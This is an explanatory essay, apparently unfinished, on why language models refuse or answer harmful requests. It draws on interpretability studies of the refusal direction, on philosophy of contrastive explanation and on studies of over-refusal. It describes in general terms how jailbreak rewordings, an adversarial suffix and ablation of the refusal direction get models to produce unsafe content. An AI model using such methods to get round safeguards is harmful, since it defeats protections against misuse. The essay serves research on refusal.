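# Why a language model refused a request, and why it did not

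## What counts as a refusal, and how researchers look for its causes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. The companies that offer these models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Refusals are one of the main protections against misuse, but models answer some requests they should decline and decline others they should answer.

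A change in wording can determine whether a model refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes how the company's model o3 answered two versions of one request. Both asked for the same technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 apologised in one sentence and stopped when the request asked directly how to do it, but calculated and supplied all the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise. The paper calls such questions "dual-use" because either version could come from someone preparing a firework display or someone building a bomb. A jailbreak is a rewording or framing of a harmful request that gets an answer when the plain request was refused.

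Asking why o3 refused the plain request, or why it did not refuse the technical one, means comparing what happened with what might have happened instead. One explanation may answer both questions, if some process inside the model ran in one case and not in the other. But the explanations may also differ in kind. For example, a smoke alarm rings because there is smoke. If no alarm rings in a burning house, the battery may be flat, or the room may never have had an alarm.

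### Four outcomes, and the cases between them

A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse it or answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts its test material into these four combinations, with 50 requests in each.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refusal, as the developer intended | Harmful compliance |
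| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Ordinary answer |

Joad and colleagues look for internal signs of refusal by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They exclude the model's errors, which are harmless requests it refused and harmful ones it answered, so that these unusual cases don't obscure the comparison. But the two groups then differ in both what the user asked and what the model did, so any internal difference between them could reflect either.

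Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, can depend on a single word. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one word with a synonym in harmless requests that models had refused. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

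Many replies do not fit the table neatly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models answered in full 17% of the time and in part 4% of the time. In 77% of cases they returned a message that did not do the task, and in 2% an error message showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. About 39% of the replies that did not do the task still gave the user something else of substance, such as guidance or resources. Compliance also varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, complied at least partly with 8% of the requests, while Qwen3 32B, from Alibaba, did so with 38% in its reasoning mode.

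Researchers also disagree about whether a reply that declines and then gives the requested information is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues count it as one, because their definition covers any reply in which the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the harmful content is compliance. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, require a refusal to contain none of the requested information, and Li and colleagues classify replies by the content they provide, regardless of any stated intention to refuse or comply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a separate label for replies that begin by complying and decline later, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) adds one for replies that only ask the user to clarify.

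When studying why a model did or did not refuse a harmful request, it is better to classify a response by whether it provides the harmful content than by whether it includes an apology, because an apology does not make the content that follows less harmful.

The method of counting refusals also affects the results. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two automatic methods with human labels for replies to 50 harmful instructions. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. It correctly labeled every answered request but only 36% of the refusals, so a study that relied on it would greatly overstate harmful compliance. A safety model used as a judge agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which much later research builds on, used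 phrase matching alongside a second score, for which another model judged whether the reply was unsafe.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service around it

A company that runs a commercial chatbot may use separate software to check the user's request, or the model's reply as it forms. If that software blocks either one, the block can look to the user just like a refusal by the model.

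Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and keep the main model from responding. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and said the classifiers would flag some harmless requests.

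Some of those catches are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that users experience this as the model refusing. Explaining such a case by Fable 5's own training would be a mistake, because the classifier made the decision. In August, an update to the safeguards cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model would have seemed more willing to discuss biology, although the change was to the safeguards.

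Anthropic at first planned to secretly hinder the use of Fable 5 to build competing models. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it would make the model less effective by means such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Nobody outside the company could have told whether these measures had caused a weak answer. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy. It now refuses such requests or sends them to a weaker model, and tells the user in either case, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!*.

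Developers who use Anthropic's API can partly separate these cases. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that a classifier's refusal comes with a special code, while a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5 differs, saying that both return the same code and that another field names the classifier responsible. A classifier can also stop a reply partway through, leaving a fragment of an answer. Fable 5 is no longer a special case, since Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models with classifiers that can decline a request.

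Studies of what happens inside a model mostly avoid this problem because researchers run them on open models, without going through a commercial service. Anyone can download an open model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

### How developers train refusal

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. In instruction tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good replies, which for harmful requests are usually refusals. In preference training, people or other models judge which replies are better, and developers train the model to give replies like those more often. Yuan and colleagues write that instruction tuning usually establishes the basic behaviour and preference training refines it.

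OpenAI trained o3 with an additional method called deliberative alignment. Developers put the written safety policy into the prompt, record the model's reasoning and answer, and then use both as training examples with the policy removed. The trained model can then reason about the policy without having it in the prompt. In the excerpts of o3's reasoning that Yuan and colleagues print, o3 discusses policy and then refuses when given the plain request, but goes straight to the calculation when given the technical version.

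Yuan and colleagues trace the difference to what refusal training teaches, which is a decision about the request: if its intent looks harmful, refuse, and otherwise comply. The technical version gave no clear sign of intent. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply. Each reply to a safety-related request gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

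*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly unsafe reply has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it doesn't help much. The model therefore does best on a risky request by helping as far as the policy allows, so partial answers are an intended result of this kind of training. For example, if a user asks which methods car thieves use most, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but not instructions.

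GPT-5 declined the technical version of the pyrotechnics request and offered general safety guidance. In a large sample of ChatGPT requests, GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points where the intent was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. Because the two models differ in many ways, Yuan and colleagues also compared a pair that differed only in safety training. In that comparison, the new method made replies safer where the intent was unclear and left safety about the same where it was malicious.

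### Tools for looking inside a model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and each token as it processes text. Joad and colleagues record them at the last token before the reply, which they treat as the point where the model commits to a response.

A list of activations marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text. A common way to find one is to subtract averages:

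*v* = (mean activations for group A) − (mean activations for group B)

If group A holds French sentences and group B their English translations, *v* should point from English towards French. Researchers use the same kind of subtraction to find the refusal direction, the line along which refused and answered requests differ on average.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract one piece of information from activations. A researcher might train one on a few hundred labelled requests, then check whether it correctly classifies new requests as harmful or harmless. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and people can often identify what a feature represents. Joad and colleagues found one that responds to questions addressed to the model as if it were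 a person with a body and a past.

Other tools change the activations and leave the researcher to watch what the model does. Steering adds a chosen direction to them:

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

Here *x* is the original activations and *α* is the strength of the push. When Arditi and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 7B along its refusal direction, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. In ablation, researchers remove a direction, a feature or a set of weights to see what the model can no longer do. For example, they could ablate the direction for French and test whether the model still replies in French. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) copy parts of the activations for a refused request into a run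 on a jailbreak version of it, and look for the smallest change that brings the refusal back.

### Reading a cause and showing one

If a probe can read harmfulness from a model's activations, the information is there, but the model may not use it when responding. Kumar and Ahuja cite a study in which the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks but still answered.

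Steering, ablation and patching can show causes, because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. But they can mislead if the change breaks the model's calculations, since a model that stops refusing for that reason provides no evidence about refusal. Kumar and Ahuja warn that pushing activations too hard takes them outside their normal range and turns the output into nonsense. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score replies in preference training, gives a similar warning about patching, especially when the researcher sets a component to zero.

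A cause is necessary if the effect does not occur without it, and sufficient if its presence is enough to produce the effect. Researchers can test necessity by removing the suspected cause and sufficiency by adding it. Arditi and colleagues claimed that the refusal direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They tested necessity by ablating the direction while the model read harmful requests, and sufficiency by adding it while the model read harmless ones.

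The two tests can pick out different parts of the same mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a small circuit that processes the words "Nobel" and "Peace", made up of the representations of the two words, a component in an early layer and a neuron in the next layer. Spoiling any one of these in a working run breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. In a failing run, restoring the neuron's output alone repairs the behaviour, but restoring the early component alone does not. A researcher who ran only the repair test would report the neuron and miss the rest of the circuit.

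Researchers can make the opposite mistake when a model has redundant components. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that patching can find activations that are enough to restore a behaviour but that the model does not need, because something else can produce the same behaviour. Ablating one of these activations changes nothing, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

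A refusal might require two steps to work, or either of two mechanisms might be enough to cause one. The explanation for why a model refused, or why it did not, depends on which is true. In the first case, the model must represent the request as harmful, and that representation must trigger a refusal. Both steps have to work for the model to refuse, so a failure at either one is enough to explain why it answered. In the second case, one mechanism is enough to explain a refusal, and an answer means that neither triggered one.

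## The view that the asymmetry lies in the question

On this view, explanations of a refusal and of a failure to refuse differ because we ask different questions about them, and the model itself may be symmetric. Someone who asks why a model refused usually wants to know what triggered the refusal, while someone who asks why it answered a harmful request usually wants to know what went wrong. The two people are comparing what happened with different alternatives, so the answers may sound like descriptions of different mechanisms even if one process settled both cases. Support for this view comes partly from the philosophy of explanation and partly from simple algebra.

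### What a why-question leaves unsaid

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and gives each question three parts:

*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

*P* is the topic, the fact to explain. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. The words of a question often give only the topic and leave the rest to context. For example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why he ate it rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it. Eve's offer of an apple answers the first question but not the second, since Adam could have turned the offer down. Context can also settle whether a question calls for a mechanism or a function, since blood circulates both because the heart pumps it and because the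 body's tissues need oxygen.

"Why did the model refuse?" is just as incomplete. The alternative to refusing might be a full answer, a question back to the user, or general safety guidance, which GPT-5 gave when it declined the technical version of the pyrotechnics request. The danger of the subject may explain why a model didn't answer in full, but not why it refused rather than offering guidance, because it could have offered guidance on the same subject. The questioner may also want different kinds of reason, such as a fact about training, a pattern in the activations, or the purpose of the safety policy.

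In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question also presupposes that its topic is true and that every other member of its contrast class is false. This presupposition fails when a model apologises and then supplies the harmful content, if the apology counts as a refusal and the content as an answer. The model has then both refused and answered, so "Why did it refuse rather than answer?" has no correct answer.

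People often explain things by contrast without being asked to. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot study in which ten people answered 100 commonsense questions and explained their choices, with no instructions about the form of the explanation. They explicitly contrasted the right answer with the wrong one in 76% of the examples from one set of questions and 64% from the other. Each question offered two answers, which probably encouraged people to contrast them.

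The choice of contrast also affects which of many causes we pick out. Hesslow (1984), in *What is a Genetic Disease*, considered this problem in medicine, where genes and environment both contribute to most illnesses. According to Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, Hesslow proposed that we explain an event by comparing it with a case where it did not happen. Suppose a child inherits an inability to process something in ordinary food and falls ill. We cite the gene if we compare the child with healthy children on the same diet, and the food if we compare the child with a healthy sibling who has the same gene but eats a special diet. Both causes contributed to the illness, and neither comparison shows that one mattered more.

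### A cause with no counterpart

The philosopher Peter Lipton offers a test for explaining contrasts in *Making a Difference*. To explain why *P* (the fact) happened rather than *Q* (the foil, which did not happen), we should cite a cause of *P* that has no counterpart in the history of not-*Q*.

In Lipton's main example, Smith has paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain, and Jones does not. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, the infection explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. This is true even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the infection would not have predicted it. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, the infection is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it no longer explains why Smith developed it and Jones did not.

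A jailbreak can work the same way. Suppose one wording gets an answer once in fifty attempts and the plain request never does. The wording may explain why the model answered that one time but refused the plain request, even though the wording nearly always fails. An auditor who reads such an explanation shouldn't conclude that the wording reliably gets around the safeguard.

Lipton reaches this condition by rejecting two alternatives. The first is to explain the fact on its own, then point out that the fact ruled out the foil. This fails for Smith and Jones, since Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting ill. It also fails when the fact does rule out the foil, because the same explanation would then work for every foil. For example, a runner's steroids may explain why the runner beat a rival who took none, but not why the runner beat a rival who also took them.

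David Lewis proposes the second alternative in *Causal Explanation*. He holds that we explain why *P* rather than *Q* by citing a cause of *P* that would not have been a cause of *Q* if *Q* had happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice.

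Contrasts are also useful for repair. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke, and an owner who has a complete list of conditions that together guarantee the smoke. Many of those conditions are also needed for the engine to run, so removing one might just stop the car. It is more useful to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a model's ability to read English is a cause of both its refusals and its harmful answers, so it doesn't explain why one happened rather than the other, and removing it wouldn't repair the model.

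### One case or two

Lipton's condition is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients, but many questions about refusal concern only one. The computer scientist Tim Miller distinguishes these situations using structural models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on others.

Alternative explananda are two outcomes that exclude each other in a single case: why *P* rather than *Q*, where *Q* is hypothetical. An explanation gives a variable whose actual value helped to cause *P*, and another value of the same variable that would have helped to cause *Q*. Congruent explananda are two outcomes that both happened, in different cases: why *P* in this case, but *Q* in that one. An explanation gives a variable that had different values in the two cases and helped to cause each outcome. (An explanandum is a thing to be explained.)

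OpenAI's o3 refused the plain request about pyrotechnics and answered the technical version, which gives an example of each. The alternative question is "Why did o3 answer the technical request rather than refuse it?" It has several good answers, including that o3 was trained to judge requests by their apparent intent and that this request was worded technically. With different training or a plainer request, o3 might have refused.

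The congruent question is "Why did o3 answer this wording when it refused that one?" o3's training can't explain the difference, because it was the same on both occasions. The explanation has to start with the wording, which differed. But if we ask why o3 answered the technical request when GPT-5 declined it, the wording is the same, so the candidate explanations are differences between the models, including their training.

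If we ask only what would have been different had the model refused, too many histories fit. Lipton explains that a second case narrows them down because it holds fixed everything the two cases share, even features that nobody has identified. Kumar and Ahuja make such a comparison between a jailbreak and the plain request behind it, using a patching method that answers a congruent question. The comparison is less informative when the cases are poorly matched. A jailbreak may differ from the plain request in length, tone, vocabulary and stated purpose, and Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences, especially when some make refusal more likely and others less likely.

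### Explaining an answer by what did not happen

People often explain a model's compliance with a harmful request by saying that nothing triggered a refusal. This explains the compliance by the absence of a trigger, and philosophers disagree about whether an absence can cause anything.

Lewis came to accept that an absence can be a cause. If a plant would have lived had someone watered it, its death depends on the lack of water, and Lewis took causation to be dependence of this kind. His view implies a vast number of causes. For example, we are alive partly because there is no nerve gas in the room, though we rarely have reason to mention it. Helen Beebee denies that absences are causes, since causation relates events and an absence is not an event. If a neighbour promised to water the plant and didn't, nobody else watered it either, and Beebee sees no purely causal ground for blaming the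 neighbour alone. The neighbour's failure can still explain the death. On Lewis's own account, explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which includes the information that nobody watered the plant.

Jonathan Schaffer defends causation by absence with cases where it is hard to deny. In many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the firing pin. The pull causes the shot by removing an obstacle. Researchers also remove an obstacle when they ablate the refusal direction and the model then answers. If removing an obstacle could never be a cause, we could not say that the ablation caused the answer or that the trigger pull caused the shot.

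The disagreement matters less for the study of refusal than it may seem, because all three philosophers can agree that the model would have refused if the missing trigger had been there. Deciding which absence to mention is harder. No classifier blocked the request, no policy reminder appeared in the prompt and no power cut stopped the computer. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, connect this problem to contrastive explanation. If we compare the request with a plain one that the same model refused, the classifier and the policy reminder were missing both times, so their absence can't explain why the model refused only the plain request. The absence of an internal signal that appeared only for the plain request is a better candidate.

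Another example from Lipton shows what such explanations depend on. A particle passes through a field and swerves. The field explains why it swerved rather than flying straight, and the foil is what would have happened without interference. If the particle had flown straight, the absence of a field would explain this, but only because particles fly straight when nothing disturbs them. Likewise, "nothing triggered a refusal" explains an answer only if the model answers by default, and analyzing the question cannot establish that it does.

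### Why some outcomes need explaining and others don't

We tend to ask why something happened when we expected something else. The expected outcome is then the obvious contrast, or foil, for the question. When things go as usual, there is no such foil, and the question may not occur to anyone.

Expectations also influence which cause people name. *Causal selection and causal decision theory* (McHugh, 2024) quotes Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's description of an effect called abnormal inflation. When an outcome needs two factors, people are more inclined to call one of them the cause if they regard it as abnormal. A forest fire needs a match and oxygen, and people blame the match. If a fire started in a sealed chamber that engineers normally keep free of oxygen, people might blame the oxygen.

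People expect a safety-trained model to refuse a request for help with a bomb, so when it answers, they ask why and look for something odd about the request. They expect it to answer a harmless request, such as one for the health benefits of yoga, so they look for a special cause only if it refuses. In both cases they are trying to explain what surprised them, which is some evidence that the habit of looking for a special cause comes from the questioner's expectations.

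What counts as normal also varies between models. Li and colleagues found that some comply with harmful requests far more often than others. Someone used to a model that rarely complies would be more surprised by a harmful answer than someone used to one that often does, even if both models produced their answers in the same way.

### The same explanation with its sign reversed

Researchers can also use numerical methods to answer contrastive questions about a model. An attribution method scores each input word by how much it contributed to the output. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced contrastive attributions for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* and tested them on two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

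Yin and Neubig's opening example is the sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary attribution gave most of the credit to "from", which helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" came next but not why that verb was "barking". When they asked why "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out. When they asked why "barking" rather than "walking", "stop" stood out. As with Adam's apple, the explanation of the same fact depended on the foil.

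The method starts from the score that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let *s*<sub>R</sub> be the score of a token that opens a refusal, such as "Sorry", and *s*<sub>A</sub> the score of one that opens an answer, such as "Sure". Their difference is a margin:

*m* = *s*<sub>R</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>

If *m* is positive, the model favours the refusal opener. If it is negative, the model favours the answer opener. Each input word *i* enters the model as a list of numbers, *x*<sub>i</sub>. The gradient of *m* with respect to *x*<sub>i</sub>, written ∇<sub>i</sub>*m*, gives the rate at which *m* changes as each of those numbers changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the word's attribution for "refuse rather than answer":

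*a*<sub>i</sub> = ∇<sub>i</sub>*m* · *x*<sub>i</sub>

For "answer rather than refuse", the fact and the foil change places. The margin becomes *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>, which is −*m*, and the attribution becomes:

∇<sub>i</sub>(−*m*) · *x*<sub>i</sub> = −*a*<sub>i</sub>

So each word has exactly the same attribution in both explanations, with the sign reversed. Take the harmless request "kill Python process", with invented numbers:

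| Word | Contribution to refusal score | Contribution to answer score | Refuse rather than answer | Answer rather than refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | +3.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Python | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| process | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The model answers by a margin of 0.5, because "kill" pushes towards refusal but the other two words together outweigh it. The last column is the one before it with the signs reversed, so it adds no information about why the model did not refuse. In a real network the attributions need not add up to the margin, because a gradient describes only small changes, but the signs still reverse exactly.

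"Process" lowers the answer score but still favours answering, because it lowers the refusal score more. Van Fraassen allows for the same thing in ordinary explanations. In one of his examples, ten outcomes each have a probability of about 0.099. A new piece of information lowers the probability of the first to 0.090 and makes the others almost impossible. This information is a good explanation of why the first happened rather than the others, although it made the first slightly less likely.

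The separate columns for the refusal and answer scores show how an asymmetry can appear when the foil is missing. If we ask only what raised the refusal score, the answer is "kill", at +3.0. If we ask only what raised the answer score, "kill" and "Python" tie at +1.0. The lists are not mirror images, since "kill" appears in both. But adding the same amount to every score would not change the model's behaviour. Its probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the mismatch between the lists does little to explain why it answered rather than refused.

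Yin and Neubig define two other contrastive measures. One compares the margin before and after erasing a word, and it changes sign in the same way. The other uses only the size of the gradient, not its direction, so it gives the same numbers for both questions.

In their user study, ten graduate students in machine learning tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 had chosen. Each student saw 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for 4,000 judgements in all. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with the ordinary gradient attribution and 65.6% with the contrastive one. With erasure, they were right 63.1% of the time using the ordinary version and 64.6% using the contrastive one. Yin and Neubig report that both gains from adding a contrast were statistically significant, but the gains are small. The study gives some support to contrastive attributions as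 explanations in general, but it tested choices between easily confused words and provides no evidence about refusals. A margin between two opening tokens would also miss a refusal that begins several sentences into a reply.

### Where a real asymmetry could come from

The sign reversal holds for one request, one model and one pair of outcomes. If explanations of refusing and answering still differ, the difference must come from the comparison case, the intervention or the default.

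A study of refusal might compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones it answered, as Joad and colleagues do. A study of jailbreaks compares harmful requests that the model answered with harmful ones it refused. Only the first comparison has to vary the subject of the request, so the two studies may find different causes in the same model, just as the explanation for the child's illness changed when the child was compared with a different one.

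Interventions can break the symmetry because they are larger than the tiny changes that a gradient describes. Suppose that *m* depends on an internal harm signal *h*, but that negative values of *h* have no effect:

*m* = max(0, *h*) − 1

If *h* is 3, the margin is 2 and the model refuses. Lowering *h* by 3 lowers the margin by 3, to −1. If *h* is −2, the margin is −1 and the model answers. Raising *h* by 3 raises the margin by only 1, to 0. The same signal controls both outcomes, but a change of a given size removes a refusal more easily than it creates one because the two changes start from different values of *h*.

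A default shows up as a part of the margin that belongs to no word. In a simple model where contributions add up, we can call it *b*:

*m* = *b* + *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>

Suppose *b* is −1. The model can refuse only if the three attributions add up to more than 1, so at least one word must push towards refusal. It can answer even if all three are zero. Changing the question from why the model refused to why it did not still reverses the sign of every attribution, but only a refusal must have a cause among the words.

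### How much the question can explain

There is a good case that the asymmetry comes entirely from the question. Swapping fact and foil exactly reverses every attribution. People look for a special cause when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which suggests that they are following their own expectations. Even the contrast between a cause and an absence can depend on wording, since "the refusal signal was missing" and "the signal was low enough to allow an answer" may describe the same activations. Anyone who believes there are two kinds of explanation should first check that both answer the same contrast, because otherwise the difference between them is not evidence about the model.

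One reply is that not every why-question has a foil. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews a debate between philosophers who hold that all scientific explanation is contrastive and others who hold that none of it really is, along with a third view that the dispute is merely about language. Someone who wants to know how a network produced a refusal, and how it produced an answer, may be asking for two causal histories, and the algebra doesn't require them to have the same structure.

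Experiments on mechanisms are a more direct reply, because models with identical margins can work differently. For example, two models could each receive one harmful and one harmless request. Model A has a fixed answer score of 1 and a component that sets the refusal score to 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Model B has a fixed refusal score of 2 and a component that sets the answer score to 0 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones.

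| | Margin, harmful request | Margin, harmless request | Margin for both after setting the component to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 − 1 = 2, refuses | 0 − 1 = −1, answers | 0 − 1 = −1, answers |
| Model B | 2 − 0 = 2, refuses | 2 − 3 = −1, answers | 2 − 0 = 2, refuses |

The two models behave alike, and if their margins depend on the words in the same way, their contrastive attributions are alike too. But setting the component to zero shows that model A answers unless something makes it refuse, while model B refuses unless something makes it answer.

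However, this result depends on fixing each component at zero. If a researcher instead fixed each component at its average output over the two requests, which is 1.5 in both models, the margin would be 0.5 in both and the difference would disappear. A researcher therefore needs a reason to think that the component outputs zero when inactive before concluding that answering is a model's default.

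## One switch that works in both directions

The simplest mechanism that could produce both outcomes is a single internal quantity with a threshold. The model refuses when the quantity is above the threshold and answers when it is below. We would explain a refusal by a high value and an answer by a low one, so the two explanations would mirror each other in the model itself, as well as in the algebra of contrastive attributions. This idea has good experimental support, because researchers have found directions in the activations of many models that they can use both to stop refusals and to cause them.

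### Removing a direction and adding it

In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) tried this on Llama 2 7B, a small chat model. They asked it how to make 16 harmful things and 16 harmless ones, such as a pie, changing only the object in each request. They measured refusal as the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure", the margin *m* from the previous section. They then calculated the average difference between the two sets of requests in the outputs of six attention heads, which move information between tokens. Adding this difference to the activations made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model agree to a harmful request. Copying the heads' outputs from a harmful request into a harmless one also caused a refusal, but the reverse copy did not prevent one.

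Arditi and colleagues extended the work to 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, or weights. For each model they recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the averages:

*r* = *μ* − *ν*

Here *μ* is the mean for the harmful instructions and *ν* the mean for the harmless ones. Researchers call *r* the difference in means. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and dividing *r* by its length gives *u*, a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction. To find how much of this direction a request's activations *x* contain, we multiply the matching entries of *u* and *x* and add up the products. The result is the projection:

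*c* = *u* · *x*

Arditi and colleagues then changed the activations in two ways:

- Removal: *x*′ = *x* − *cu*
- Addition: *x*′ = *x* + *r*

In tests on 100 harmful instructions, the unchanged models refused nearly all of them, but after removal they refused far fewer and often produced unsafe content. The unchanged models normally answered a set of 100 harmless instructions, but after addition they refused these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to discuss the benefits of yoga.

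Arditi and colleagues also tested the models' other abilities to check whether removal had damaged them more broadly. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic hardly changed, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions, such as those on conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, which may explain the drop.

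Arditi and colleagues found further support in a jailbreak, a string of characters that made the small model Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests when added to the end of them. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with this string, and with a random string of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with random strings. With the jailbreak string, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions. In this case, strong activation along the refusal direction explained why the model refused, and weak activation explained why it answered. The test covered only one string in one small model.

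Arditi and colleagues named the direction for what it does, and they don't claim to know what it means. They say it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Why removal and addition are not opposites

An example with two numbers in place of thousands shows what the interventions do. Suppose the average activations are:

- Harmful instructions: *μ* = (7, 5)
- Harmless instructions: *ν* = (3, 2)

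The difference in means is *r* = (4, 3). Its length is 5, so *u* = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average projects to 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 8.6, and the harmless average projects to 3.6. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the projection is above 6.

A new harmful request produces activations (6, 7). Their projection onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 9, so the model refuses. Removing this direction subtracts 9 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (−1.2, 1.6), which has a projection of zero, so the model answers. The table compares this request with two harmless ones.

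| Request | Projection at first | After removal | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (6, 7) | 9, refuses | 0, answers | 14, refuses |
| Harmless, (2, 4) | 4, answers | 0, answers | 9, refuses |
| Harmless, (1, −0.5) | 0.5, answers | 0, answers | 5.5, answers |

Removing the direction sets the projection to zero whatever it was before, while adding *r* raises it by 5 from wherever it started. Adding *r* is therefore enough to make the model refuse the second request but not the third. Subtracting *r* would undo the addition. Adding *r* does not undo removal, however, because removal erases the projection's original value. If we remove the direction from the harmful request and then add *r*, the projection goes from 9 to 0 to 5, and the model still answers.

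Arditi and colleagues also applied the two interventions in different places. They added the direction at one layer, so later layers could still respond to the change, but removed it at every layer, so no later layer could restore it. If one intervention worked better than the other, this difference might be the reason.

Removal also rests on the assumption that a projection of zero means no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that there is no good reason to assume this, because typical activations are often far from zero. In the example above, the average harmless instruction has a projection of 3.6, so removal pushes a request well past the ordinary harmless range. In one model they tested, whose design differs from that of most chat models, removal produced nonsense.

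Their alternative sets the projection to the harmless average to get an answer and to the harmful average to get a refusal. In the example, these settings would be 3.6 and 8.6. Because both interventions set the projection to an average, this is a fairer test of whether one switch works in both directions. Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models. In Llama 3 8B, whether the model refused depended largely on the setting and much less on whether the request was harmful. The setting controlled refusal less completely in some of the other models.

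This is good evidence for a switch, but it doesn't support the idea that answering is the default. The method produces an answer by moving the activations to where they normally are for harmless requests, so it doesn't show what the model would do if the mechanism were inactive.

### Equal pushes in opposite directions

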